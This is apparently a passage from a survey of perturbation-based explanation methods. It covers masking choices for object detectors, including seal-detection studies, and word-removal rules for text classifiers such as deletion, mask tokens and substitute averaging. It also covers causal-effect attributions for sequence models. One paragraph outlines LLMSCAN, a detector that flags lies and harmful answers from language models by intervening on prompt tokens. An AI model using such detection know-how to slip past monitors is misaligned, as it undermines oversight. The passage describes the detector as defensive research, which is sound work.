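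If the dog contributes more to the frisbee detection than the frisbee does, an accurate map will peak on the dog and count as a miss. A tool that marked the middle of every predicted box without testing anything would nearly always score a hit. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the detector uses only the object. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) points out that misses may be the most informative cases, because they can show that a network is using an unexpected part of the image.

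One remedy is to combine the pointing game with a test that alters the highlighted pixels and checks whether the output changes. According to *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), using both can reveal that a network recognises a class in an effective but counterintuitive way. A map that fails the pointing game but passes the second test is evidence of this.

The share of a map that falls inside the box also depends heavily on the tool. *On Thin Ice*, the harbour seal study, applied three tools to the same detector and photographs. On average, 68% of the highlighted pixels were inside the seals' boxes for LayerCAM, 59% for HiResCAM and 49% for LIME. These figures cannot all accurately measure how much the detector relies on the surrounding ice. LIME's highest-scoring pixel was inside the box for 92% of the seals, but the researchers had modified LIME to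 suppress regions far from a detection, which makes this result more likely.

Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, still recommend the share inside the box as a simple check for reliance on context. But they warn that a map can look biologically sensible without reflecting what the model used, and they advise testing maps by changing the image.

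In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) instead train the detector itself to concentrate its attention spatially. They report better detection and more compact maps. If these maps do better in the pointing game, it may be partly because the detector has changed, not because the explanation has become more accurate.

### What a mask adds to the picture

Altering pixels is a more direct test than comparing a map with a box, but the result depends on what replaces them. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) notes that replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise creates misleading effects more easily than blurring them, because it introduces sharp contrasts. This is a particular concern for detectors, which have to find where objects begin and end, since a black rectangle on a lawn adds four edges that were not in the photograph.

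*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) shows a mask that changes an image almost imperceptibly but completely alters a classifier's prediction. Blur makes such effects less likely, but it also removes less information, especially from scenes that are already smooth, such as a seashore. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes how a blurred region largely keeps its average colour and may take in some colour from just outside the mask. Black and white fills erase both colour and structure.

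Changes to an image can also create detections. In Navaratnarajah and colleagues' experiment on RT-DETR, altering pixels produced a new detection 2,567 times and removed the original one 97 times. A matching rule may then mistake a new box for the original detection.

A lost detection is ambiguous too. If masking the area around an object makes its box disappear, the detector may have relied on the context, or it may have failed because the mask made the scene look too strange.

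### Seals on ice

*On Thin Ice* compared several ways of replacing image patches on the same seals. The researchers trained Faster R-CNN on drone photographs from Glacier Bay National Park and used 76 test images. They divided each image into small patches of similar colour and selected those that touched a seal's box. If too few patches touched the box, they added a ring around it with a thickness of about 2% of the image size. They altered one patch at a time, choosing the one that most lowered the detector's confidence in the seal.

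A detection counted as lost if no box with the same label and an IoU above 0.2 remained, or if the matching box's confidence fell below 0.5.

| Replacement | Detections lost | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average background colour | 97.33% | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 80.00% | 0.87 |
| Blur | 21.33% | 0.27 |

In the first row, nearly every seal has a set of necessary pixels in or near its box. In the last row, the search found no such set for almost four in five seals. The researchers conclude that the detector relies on the outline and coherent features of the seal's body, which survive a mild blur, and not on shortcuts from the context. Reliance on the body is plausible, but the experiment cannot support the claim about context because it never altered the ice beyond the thin ring. The researchers also acknowledge that their edits may take the images out of distribution, which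 would mix the effect of removing the seal with the effect of the edit.

They report a 100% success rate for black masks, but only among the 40 images that "produced successful counterfactuals", so this figure is not comparable with the others. They infer that colour matters little to the detector, since black worked as well as the average background colour. But the same detector sometimes mistook black ice for a seal, which suggests that darkness plays some part.

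A companion study by much of the same team, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tested the context directly. It used a different detector, YOLOv9, on seal photographs from the same park. The team first replaced the seals with plausible ice or water, and the detector then found nothing in 36 of 44 images (82%). Next, they placed the seals from each image in 15 new settings. The detector missed every seal in only 42 of the 660 resulting images (6.4%), and it usually found seals even in an office or a city. It failed most often on beaches, at 32%.

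This is better evidence that the seal matters more than the ice. But the 6.4% may be too low, because the study counted a detection as lost only if no box remained anywhere in the image. Some of the new backgrounds produced false detections, such as studio equipment labelled as seals. If the detector missed the real seal but reported one of these objects, the image would not have counted as a failure.

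Inpainting is not a neutral replacement either. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues argue that it keeps images close to those the detector was trained on, unlike masks and blur. But when they replaced seals with boats, one fill left no detection, while another that looked much like it was detected as a seal with confidence 0.45. The detector still labelled half of the 20 convincing boats as seals. Removing one seal also sometimes raised the detector's confidence in a neighbouring seal, so the seals were part of one another's context.

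### One frisbee under three masking values

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of replacement can change the causes of a detection. A detector with a confidence threshold of 0.50 finds a white frisbee next to a dog on a lawn, with confidence 0.80. We replace the frisbee, then the dog, then everything outside the frisbee's box, and record the confidence of the matching box each time.

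| Part replaced | Black | Blur | Inpainted grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisbee | 0.10 (lost) | 0.60 (kept) | 0.05 (lost) |
| Dog | 0.42 (lost) | 0.72 (kept) | 0.65 (kept) |
| Everything outside the frisbee's box | 0.35 (lost) | 0.70 (kept) | 0.62 (kept) |

When the mask is black, the frisbee and the dog are both necessary. When it is a blur, neither is, perhaps because the blurred frisbee is still a pale, round patch beside something like a dog. When it is inpainted grass, only the frisbee is necessary. Since the detection survives when grass replaces the dog, blacking out the dog probably removed the detection because the mask's hard edge ran along the rim of the frisbee.

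The last row tests whether the contents of the box are sufficient. They are sufficient when the rest of the image is masked with blur or grass, but not with black, so a search that used black would have to include pixels from outside the box. It might add a strip of lawn that makes the frisbee look normal, and the set would then count as "not fully inside" although the frisbee is enough on ordinary grass. Some of the sets that Navaratnarajah and colleagues found may extend outside the box for this reason. Repeating their measurement with several masking values would show how many.

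When inpainting removed the dog from Dreyer and colleagues' photograph, the detector no longer found the frisbee. This is stronger evidence that the dog mattered than the result in this example, where a black patch covered the dog. But something in the new background could still have caused the change. Filling the space in several different ways would show whether the detection depended on the dog.

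## What does it mean to remove a word from a text?

To test whether a classifier labels "The film was not good" negative because of the word "not", we need a replacement rule that specifies what the classifier receives in place of "not". In a photograph, we can cover a region with a black or grey patch, but no word is as uninformative as a plain grey patch. Researchers use at least six replacement rules, and each produces a different input to compare with the original sentence.

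### Six ways to take out "not"

The simplest rule is to delete the word. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves "The film was good", which the classifier will probably label positive. That is an ordinary sentence, but it contradicts the original, whereas a patch over part of a photograph mostly withholds information. Deletion also moves "good" from fifth place to fourth, and language models use word position. Deleting "film" instead gives "The was not good", which hardly anyone would write. The same rule produces a fluent sentence for one word and a broken one for another, so the two scores do not measure the same kind of change.

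Replacing a word with a placeholder keeps the other words where they are. BERT, a 2018 language model on which many text classifiers build, was trained to predict words hidden behind a special mask token. If that token replaces "not", the classifier receives a sentence with a hidden word before "good". Some researchers use the token for unknown words instead.

Two other rules act inside the network. Every token first becomes an embedding, a list of numbers, and we can set all the numbers for "not" to zero. The network still processes these zeros as an embedding, but one that no word has. Alternatively, we can block attention, the mechanism through which tokens in a transformer exchange information. This leaves the sentence unchanged but prevents the other tokens from receiving information from "not".

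Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, objected that a zeroed token produces a sentence unlike any in the training data, which makes the scores misleading. Their alternative fills the gap with many plausible words and averages the classifier's answers:

Σ p(w | the other words) × f(sentence with w),

where p is the probability that BERT gives to the word w in that place and f is the classifier's confidence in the original label. Suppose the classifier is 0.90 confident that our review is negative, and BERT proposes "very" with probability 0.5, "pretty" with 0.3 and "not" with 0.2. If the confidences for the three sentences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.90, the average is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.22, and "not" gets a score of 0.90 − 0.22 = 0.68. If deleting "not" lowers the confidence to 0.03, its score under deletion is 0.87.

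The remaining rule has a language model write one fluent alternative. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, look for a small edit that changes the label. Their program hides an influential word, uses a BERT-type model to propose substitutes, and gives each new sentence the cost

−(p − α × d),

where p is the classifier's probability for the desired label, d is the distance in meaning from the original, and α sets how much that distance counts. The program accepts a sentence if p exceeds chance by a set margin. With two labels and a margin of 0.2, p must be at least 0.7. If no sentence qualifies, the search continues from the cheapest one.

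For our review, the result might be "The film was very good". The label then changes both because "not" was removed and because "very" was added, and the test cannot separate the two effects. Fluent rewrites may also leave the label unchanged. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five ways of producing such rewrites for a BERT classifier. Large language models wrote the most natural rewrites but often failed to change the classifier's output, while older methods that use the classifier's internals to choose substitutes usually succeeded.

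| Replacement rule | What the classifier receives | Causal question |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "The film was good" | Would the label change if the text lacked this word? |
| Mask or unknown token | The sentence with a placeholder before "good" | Would it change if this word were illegible? |
| Zero the embedding | The sentence with an all-zero vector before "good" | Would it change if this position held none of the word's numbers? |
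| Block attention | The full sentence, with "not" cut off from the rest | Would it change if the network could not read this position? |
| Average over substitutes | "The film was very good", "The film was pretty good" and so on | Does this word change the label compared with what usually stands here? |
| Fluent alternative | "The film was very good" | Would it change if the text read like this instead? |

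### Tokens, words and phrases

A language model reads tokens, which may be only fragments of words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for explanations, gives the example of a tokeniser that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Deleting "sp" leaves "ending", so it substitutes a word with an unrelated meaning instead of removing a piece of information from the text.

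Splitting a word into several tokens can also affect the output by itself. According to *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), language models generally do better on texts in which no word is split. A substitute that the tokeniser splits might therefore change the answer for reasons unrelated to the word it replaced.

Negation often depends on such fragments. If the review reads "The film was unwatchable" and the tokeniser splits off "un", removing that token reverses the meaning. If the split falls elsewhere, removing the token that contains "un" leaves nonsense. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024), a study of negation through prefixes and suffixes, found that models recognise it better when the splits fall between the meaningful parts of a word. Models can also combine the pieces after a bad split, so the negation may not be in any single token.

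Deleting whole words avoids this problem, but their effects still depend on one another. Suppose our classifier's confidence in "negative" falls from 0.90 to 0.03 when we delete "not", to 0.70 when we delete "good", and to 0.45 when we delete both. Of the two words, only "not" is a cause of the label by the but-for test. But "not" makes the review negative only because "good" follows it, so the natural unit is the phrase "not good".

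Grammar also ties words together. In "The films were not good", replacing "films" with "film" requires changing "were" to "was". Words in a file are as causally independent as pixels, but to keep a sentence grammatical, we sometimes have to change two variables to test one.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) lets the user choose between paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. To find phrases, its method builds a tree showing which words depend grammatically on which others, divides the tree into branches below a maximum length, and merges some of the very short ones. The Captum library lets users define their own units, so that a city's name can count as one unit. Otherwise, changing only "Palm" in the name of a Florida city would produce a place that doesn't exist.

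Removing a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, although a later "it" may lose its reference. The explanation is coarser, however, because a long sentence can contain one decisive word and twenty irrelevant ones. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses sentences because scores for single tokens are noisy. It trains a separate model on prompts and responses to estimate which prompt sentences influenced which response sentences. Explaining a new response then requires no further queries to the language model, which saves money, but the explanation only predicts the effect of removing a sentence, since nobody removes it and observes the result.

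### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Whatever the unit, researchers need a way to check whether a chosen set of words really mattered. Two common measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. If f(x) is the classifier's confidence in its original label for the text x, then

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the chosen words kept),

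comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(the chosen words removed).

A low sufficiency score is better because the chosen words alone preserve the classifier's confidence, while a high comprehensiveness score is better because the classifier loses confidence without them. In our example, removing "not good" lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.45, so the phrase has a comprehensiveness of 0.45. If the confidence is 0.88 with "not good" alone, the phrase has a sufficiency of 0.02.

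These measures are graded versions of the sufficiency and necessity tests for pixels. Researchers usually average them over several sizes, for example keeping 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words to measure sufficiency. Both formulas include a rule for replacing removed words, so the same explanation can get different scores under different rules.

### Is the answer to a strange input about the word?

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) systematically compared the replacement rules and asked why it should matter that an altered text is out of distribution. The usual worry was that one cannot tell whether a drop in the model's confidence comes from the lost information or from the unusual input.

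They reject this argument in its simple form. For a given trained model, the experimenter replaced some words and the prediction changed, so the cause of the drop is unambiguous. A model trained on such texts might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

Hase and colleagues base their own argument on what people take an explanation to mean. Someone who reads that "not" was important expects to learn how the model came to treat "not" as evidence. The explanation should therefore depend on the training data, not on accidents such as the model's random starting values. They give the example of a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain any of its answers, we replace the one word with a mask token, so every explanation compares the classifier's response to the original word with its response to a lone mask token. The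 training data never contained a lone mask token, so the response to it depends largely on the starting values and the settings of the training procedure.

Two copies of our review classifier that differ only in their random starting values could both be 0.90 confident that "The film was not good" is negative. Masking "not" might lower the first network's confidence to 0.60 and the second's to 0.15, so "not" would score 0.30 in the first and 0.75 in the second. Each score correctly describes what its own network does, but the scores don't measure how much the networks differ in their treatment of "not" in ordinary reviews, where they may hardly differ at all. The objection therefore successfully defends the causal claim about the altered input, though Hase and colleagues are right that readers usually want to know something more general.

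They compared five ways to remove tokens: blocking attention to them, replacing them with the mask token, deleting them, replacing them with the zero vector, and averaging over substitutes. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on SST-2 (film reviews) and SNLI (pairs of sentences that may contradict each other). They then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random, using the same tokens for every rule, and took the drop in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the models.

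Blocking attention and the mask token preserved accuracy best. For BERT on SST-2, the zero vector lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. For RoBERTa on the same data, deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did. Averaging was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule. This last result may not show that the substituted texts were unfamiliar to the classifier, because if BERT replaces a hidden "good" with "bad", the classifier can process the new sentence correctly and still not predict the original label.

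To remedy this, Hase and colleagues train the model on altered texts. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label but most of its tokens removed. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points. It improved accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points and removed nearly all the differences between the rules.

Training on altered texts also changed the scores of explanations. Hase and colleagues tested eight search and scoring methods on the six datasets, with about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. One was random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best. On SNLI, the ordinary model was 1.5 points more confident when given only the words random search chose than when given the full text. The model trained on altered texts was 15.4 points less confident. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions,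 the comprehensiveness of random search's explanations was 55.8 for the ordinary model and 31.6 for the model trained on altered texts.

Ordinary models thus appear to have small sufficient sets partly because their confidence is erratic on nearly empty texts. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) had already found extreme examples by removing the least important words one at a time while the prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words remained, which looked like nonsense to people, yet the models were as confident as before.

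Only the local search designed by Hase and colleagues consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random sets, tries small changes to each and keeps the changes that improve the score. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

### Do likely substitutes solve the problem?

Averaging over likely words keeps the sentence fluent, but it can miss a word's importance, and more training cannot fix this. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "hot air balloons". If we hide "hot", BERT restores it with a probability of 0.9997. The average is almost exactly the original confidence, so "hot" scores about zero whether or not the classifier relies on it. The score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer.

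This affects a large share of words. BERT's first guess for a hidden word was correct 49% of the time on film reviews and 60 to 65% on the two other datasets. Its average confidence in its correct guesses was above 0.8.

Kim and colleagues had reported that their method beat both the zero vector and the unknown token. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result but traced it to the test, which replaced important words with BERT's suggestions, as the method does. They ran the test both ways on film reviews, where a lower score is better:

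| Method being tested | Test deletes words | Test uses BERT's substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over substitutes | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.424 | 0.507 |

Each method outperforms the others on tests that use its own rule for replacing words. Pham and colleagues argue that the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests also have this bias. On four tests that avoid it, they found no evidence that averaging was better than plain deletion.

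They also found that deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, while deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26. Fluent substitutes should therefore help more when many words are removed at once. In line with this, when Pham and colleagues deleted the words LIME ranked highest, retrained the classifier and measured its loss of accuracy, LIME did slightly better with BERT's substitutes. But it didn't agree better with the words that people had marked.

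*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) explains the trouble with "hot" in causal terms. Intervening on an input requires drawing its replacement without regard to the other inputs. Choosing a replacement to fit the other inputs instead gives an observational quantity, the model's expected output when only those inputs are known. For "hot air balloons", this expectation hardly changes when "hot" is removed, because the missing word is easy to guess. The near-zero score correctly reflects that "hot" adds little information to its neighbours, but it does not show whether the classifier uses the word.

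*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) supports this distinction with a model that predicts whether people will repay loans. Changing the inputs that the interventional scores ranked highest lowered the predicted risk far more than changing those that the observational scores ranked highest. The paper concludes that interventional scores are better for most explanations of a model, while observational scores describe the data.

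This advice is hard to follow with text. Drawing a word without regard to its neighbours is a proper intervention, but it could produce "The film was Tuesday good", a sentence unlike anything in the training data. Choosing a word that fits the sentence avoids this problem but makes the new word depend on its neighbours. We face the same choice with photographs, between a grey patch and inpainted grass, but a single odd word can disrupt a short sentence much more than a small patch disrupts a picture.

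### Models that never learned to read a gap

A mask token can stand in for a removed word in BERT because BERT learned to interpret mask tokens during training. Generative models such as GPT-5 or Gemma learn to predict the next token and often have no mask token. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how the usual rules for removing words affect such a model. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one trained to follow general instructions.

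They first measured how surprising 200 original texts were under each version, using the probability it gave to their tokens. Then they replaced the 10 to 50% of tokens that an attribution method had ranked highest, and counted an altered text as out of distribution if it was more surprising than 99% of the originals. The table shows the average share of film reviews that became out of distribution for the instruction-following version, for each of three methods of choosing the tokens.

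| Replacement rule | Tokens chosen by gradient size | Chosen by zeroing one token at a time | Chosen by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Unknown token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Blocked attention | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Rewriting by Pythia-1.4B | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Rewriting by GPT-J | 8.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |

For BERT-type models, Hase and colleagues recommended removing a word by blocking attention to it or by replacing it with the mask token. Both rules do badly here, and deletion usually does better, so the recommendation evidently does not carry over from one kind of language model to another.

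For the fine-tuned version of Gemma, no rule produced more than 2.3% out-of-distribution texts, but this may be because the model had become worse at detecting strange text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning weakens a model's general knowledge of language.

Their alternative is to have a second language model, the editor, rewrite the chosen words so that the label changes. They train editors by hiding 5 to 50% of the words in labelled texts and having the editor restore them from the label and the remaining words. To test an attribution method, they hide the 10% of tokens it ranks highest, give the editor the opposite label and check whether the rewritten text gets that label. If not, they hide another 10%, up to half the text. A good method should need few changes to flip the label.

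For the fine-tuned model, the ranking of the attribution methods was similar under every replacement rule. For the instruction-following model, only the three editors produced similar rankings, while those from the other rules differed from the editors' and from one another. Switching from the mask token to deletion could therefore change which method ranks first. The editors' agreement is encouraging, but it does not prove that their ranking is correct, because all three learned the same task in the same way.

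The tests also gave little basis for ranking the methods. On film reviews, the best method for the fine-tuned model had to change about 33% of the tokens, compared with about 45% for random choice. For the instruction-following model, the best method had to change about 41%. On news articles, no method consistently beat random choice for that model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that an editor may exploit a shortcut in the model whose output it is meant to change, and that they tested only classification.

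Researchers still have not settled on a common replacement for removed words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites prompt sentences with the token that normally marks the end of a text. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the padding token that normally fills short inputs. All three measure how faithful their explanations are by the effect of these replacements, so we cannot compare their scores directly.

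*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a further problem with tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its importance score. If one method gives 100 tokens an average score of 0.6 and another gives them an average of 0.3, the test keeps about 60 tokens for the first and 30 for the second. The first method may look better only because the model sees more of the text. The paper therefore rescales the scores so that the test keeps the same expected number of tokens for every method.

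### When one token decides the answer

Deletion can have drastic effects even in current commercial models. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (October 2026) studied CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about causes and effects from templates. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same question 100 times, then 100 more times for each token, with that token removed.

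The model always answered one question correctly, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" made it almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any of several unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100%. With so many repetitions, randomness in the model's sampling can't explain such changes.

Removing information that the questions logically require had much less effect. Deleting the background conditions and the description of which variable affects which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Even without some or all of the probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably rely on superficial patterns in the templates. A simple classifier trained on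 such patterns reached 87% accuracy, which shows that the patterns are enough to answer most of the questions correctly.

By the but-for test, "hard" was a cause of the right answer to the first question, but it's less clear what this reveals about the model. The model may have relied on the word, or it may have failed without it because the deletion left the fragment "-working". Replacing "hard-working" with another adjective of similar length would help to distinguish these explanations. The second question suggests that some answers are so finely balanced that almost any edit can change them, in which case a large effect wouldn't show that the deleted token carried relevant information.

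*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that tests that remove or mask words are unsuitable for large language models. A model may ignore the text and answer from knowledge it acquired in training, or it may refuse to answer when the text looks unnatural. The paper also criticises generated substitutes, since they can introduce artefacts of their own.

Stored knowledge seems to be a less serious problem than the others. If a model gives the same answer with or without a passage, the passage was not necessary for that answer, which is useful to know. This becomes misleading only when a test assumes that some part of the input must have been important and penalizes every explanation that doesn't identify it. A refusal is a more serious problem, because the output changes for a reason unrelated to the meaning of the missing words.

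### Training a model to accept gaps

If models misread gaps because their training texts had none, one remedy is to train them on texts with gaps. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended Hase and colleagues' idea. They left half of the texts in each training batch intact and masked a random share of each remaining text, between 0 and 100%. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on complete texts, although training took up to about twice as long and was sometimes unstable on two artificial datasets.

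One way to test whether masked fine-tuning worked is to mask the entire text. Only the text's length remains, so a model that handles masking properly should do at least as well as one that always gives the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while those with masked fine-tuning reached it. Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to compare the network's internal values on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. After masked fine-tuning, the test consistently found no sign of unfamiliar inputs, but such a test cannot prove that there is no difference.

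Once masking was made safe, explanations that use it became the most faithful of the nine kinds tested. Faithfulness is measured as the area between two accuracy curves, one for masking the supposedly important words first and one for masking random words. On film reviews, masking one word at a time scored 51.6, against 12.2 for a simple gradient method. Part of the gap arises because the masking method, unlike the gradient method, distinguishes words that support a label from words that oppose it.

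Masked training teaches the model to predict the label from the words that remain, so a gap is still not neutral. If most reviews containing "The film was [MASK] good" are positive, the model will learn to answer "positive" when we mask "not". If the hidden word is easy to guess, as "hot" is before "air balloons", a well-trained model should answer much as if the word were there. Highly predictable words may therefore score low, as they do when we average over substitutes, but here the low score reflects how the network itself handles the gap.

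The method also requires a specially trained model, so it cannot explain one that a company has already released. It does not transfer directly to generative models either, but Madsen and colleagues suggest adapting it by adding masked tokens to a generative model's training or by telling an instruction-following model that some content may appear as "REDACTED".

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the difficulty by using a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position. Its mask token therefore comes to represent a position that holds no information. The paper uses this token as the starting point for Integrated Gradients, which moves each embedding in small steps from the mask token to the actual word and adds up the effect on the output. The model was trained on the tokens at both ends of this path, but not on the mixtures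 between them.

Correcting a model's output takes less computation than retraining the model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, observe that missing inputs often push a model towards one label. In their example, a classifier of brain scans changes its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when they mask irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. They measure this bias by how much masking changes the overall share of each label.

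Their correction leaves the model unchanged and applies a formula to its scores for the labels, z:

corrected scores = Wz + b,

where W is a table of numbers and b a list of them. They choose both so that the corrected answers for masked inputs match the model's answers for complete ones as closely as possible. With four possible answers, this means setting only 20 numbers. They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with medical exam questions, replacing up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS", and report that such corrections often reduce the bias more than retraining does.

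A formula this simple can restore the balance between labels, but it can't account for which word is missing from a particular question. The explanation also applies to the corrected model, not to the model that people use. The correction requires the scores behind each answer, which some companies do not provide. Someone who can only send text to a model and read its replies also cannot zero an embedding or block attention, so their remaining options are deleting words, inserting placeholders and writing substitutes.

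## What changes when the output is a sequence of words?

A generative language model reads the tokens it has already written before it chooses the next one, so changing a word of the prompt can affect a later word of the answer directly or through the words in between. Researchers had already met this difficulty in networks that forecast measurements over time.

### Average causal effect

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat a trained network as a structural causal model and measure the effect of one input on one output, averaged over many examples. If we set the input x_i to the value α, its average causal effect on the output y is

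E[y | do(x_i := α)] − baseline,

where E stands for the average output. The direct way to find this average is to set x_i to α in every training example, leave the other inputs as they are, and run the network on each. The baseline is the same quantity averaged over all the values x_i can take, each treated as equally likely. An effect of zero means that α leads to the same average output as a value picked at random.

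Suppose a network multiplies two inputs, y = ab, where a ranges from 0 to 10 and b averages 4. Setting a to 3 gives an average output of 12. The baseline is 5 × 4 = 20, so the average causal effect of a = 3 is −8, whatever b is in a particular example. Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They criticise Integrated Gradients because, with a starting point of a = 2 and b = 2, it gives a = 3 a score of 3.5 when b is 5 and 51 when b is 100. But the average effect describes only how the network behaves in general. If we want to explain one output, the larger score is reasonable, since raising a by 1 adds 100 to the output when b is 100 and only 5 when b is 5.

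The method assumes that inputs do not cause one another, as ReX does for pixels. The means and covariances of the other inputs (a covariance measures how two quantities vary together) are then the same under every intervention, and one can compute them once from the training data. This makes a cheaper approximation possible:

E[y | do(x_i := α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σ H_jk × Cov(x_j, x_k).

Here f is the network, and μ is the average input with x_i set to α. H_jk is a second derivative at μ, which measures how the effect of x_j changes as x_k changes, and the sum runs over all pairs of inputs. First-order terms drop out because deviations above and below the mean cancel. If the network multiplies two inputs other than x_i, with means of 3 and 4 and a covariance of 2, then f(μ) is 12 and the correction adds 2, which gives the exact average of 14. For more complicated functions the result is approximate.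 It also depends on how the network behaves at the average input, which may not resemble any real input, just as the average of many sentences' embeddings does not represent a sentence.

### When outputs become inputs

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and passes an internal state from each step to the next. A diagram of the network therefore contains a loop, and a causal model with a loop may not have a unique solution. To remove the loop, Chattopadhyay and colleagues unfold the network into one copy per time step, so that every arrow points forward in time. If the network only reads a sequence it is given, its inputs still do not cause one another, and the approximation works as before.

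The assumption fails when each output becomes the next input. Suppose a network forecasts an aeroplane's movements. Given a roll angle of 2 degrees at second 10, it predicts 3 degrees for second 11, then uses that prediction as its next input. If we set the angle at second 10 to 8 degrees instead, the prediction changes, and so may every later input. The averages in the training data are wrong for these later inputs because they describe flights in which nobody intervened.

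To correct this, the researchers simulate the intervention's effects. For each value α, they take every training sequence up to the chosen moment, set the input at that moment to α, and let the network generate the rest, feeding its outputs back in as inputs. They then use the means and covariances of these simulated sequences in the same formula. This takes many more runs, so they also estimate how far back an output depends on its inputs and ignore earlier ones.

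The researchers tested the method on a recurrent network that classified sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers were near 1 in one class and near −1 in the other, and the rest were noise. The network was right 98.94% of the time. The causal method gave positive effects to the first two numbers and zero to the third, while Integrated Gradients attributed the prediction to all three. To check this, the researchers replaced each of the three numbers with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. They concluded that the network never used the third number.

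That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because each replacement left the other two numbers in place. Replacing even the first number changed only 0.2% of predictions, so the numbers evidently can substitute for one another, like "dull" and "tedious" in the film review. The third number could be a substitute too, and replacing the numbers in pairs would show whether it is.

The second experiment used a network that fed its outputs back as inputs, trained on flight data from NASA. In one flight, a slippery runway had kept the pilot from braking in time. The researchers looked for causes of the network's output for sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown, and found strong effects from acceleration, pitch and roll up to 7 seconds earlier. A normal flight showed no such pattern. They note that the result agrees with the flight recorder's report. This is encouraging, but the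 report describes what happened to the aeroplane, and a network could make the same forecast for other reasons.

*LLMSCAN* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2025) adapts the average causal effect to large language models to detect lies and harmful answers, but it avoids the problem of long outputs. It replaces each prompt token with a dash and measures how much the model's attention scores change. When it intervenes on a layer, it measures the effect on the first output token only. A detector trained on these measurements can flag an answer before it is complete. The measurements do not show which prompt words caused the answer, because a token can change the attention scores a lot without changing what the model writes.

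### Two effects of one prompt word

Suppose someone asks a model to "suggest a small pet and say what it eats", and it replies "A hamster. It eats seeds." We want to know whether the word "small" was a cause of the word "seeds".

For simplicity, let the model choose only between a hamster and a dog. It writes "hamster" with probability 0.70 if the prompt contains "small" and 0.10 if it doesn't. Once it has written "A hamster. It eats", the next word is "seeds" with probability 0.80 if the prompt contains "small" and 0.79 if it doesn't. The model never writes "seeds" after choosing a dog.

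If we delete "small" from the prompt but hold the first part of the answer fixed, the probability of "seeds" falls by only 0.01, which is the direct effect of the prompt word. If we delete "small" and let the model generate the whole answer again, the probability falls by 0.48, from 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 to 0.10 × 0.79 = 0.079. This is the total effect, which includes the effect through "hamster".

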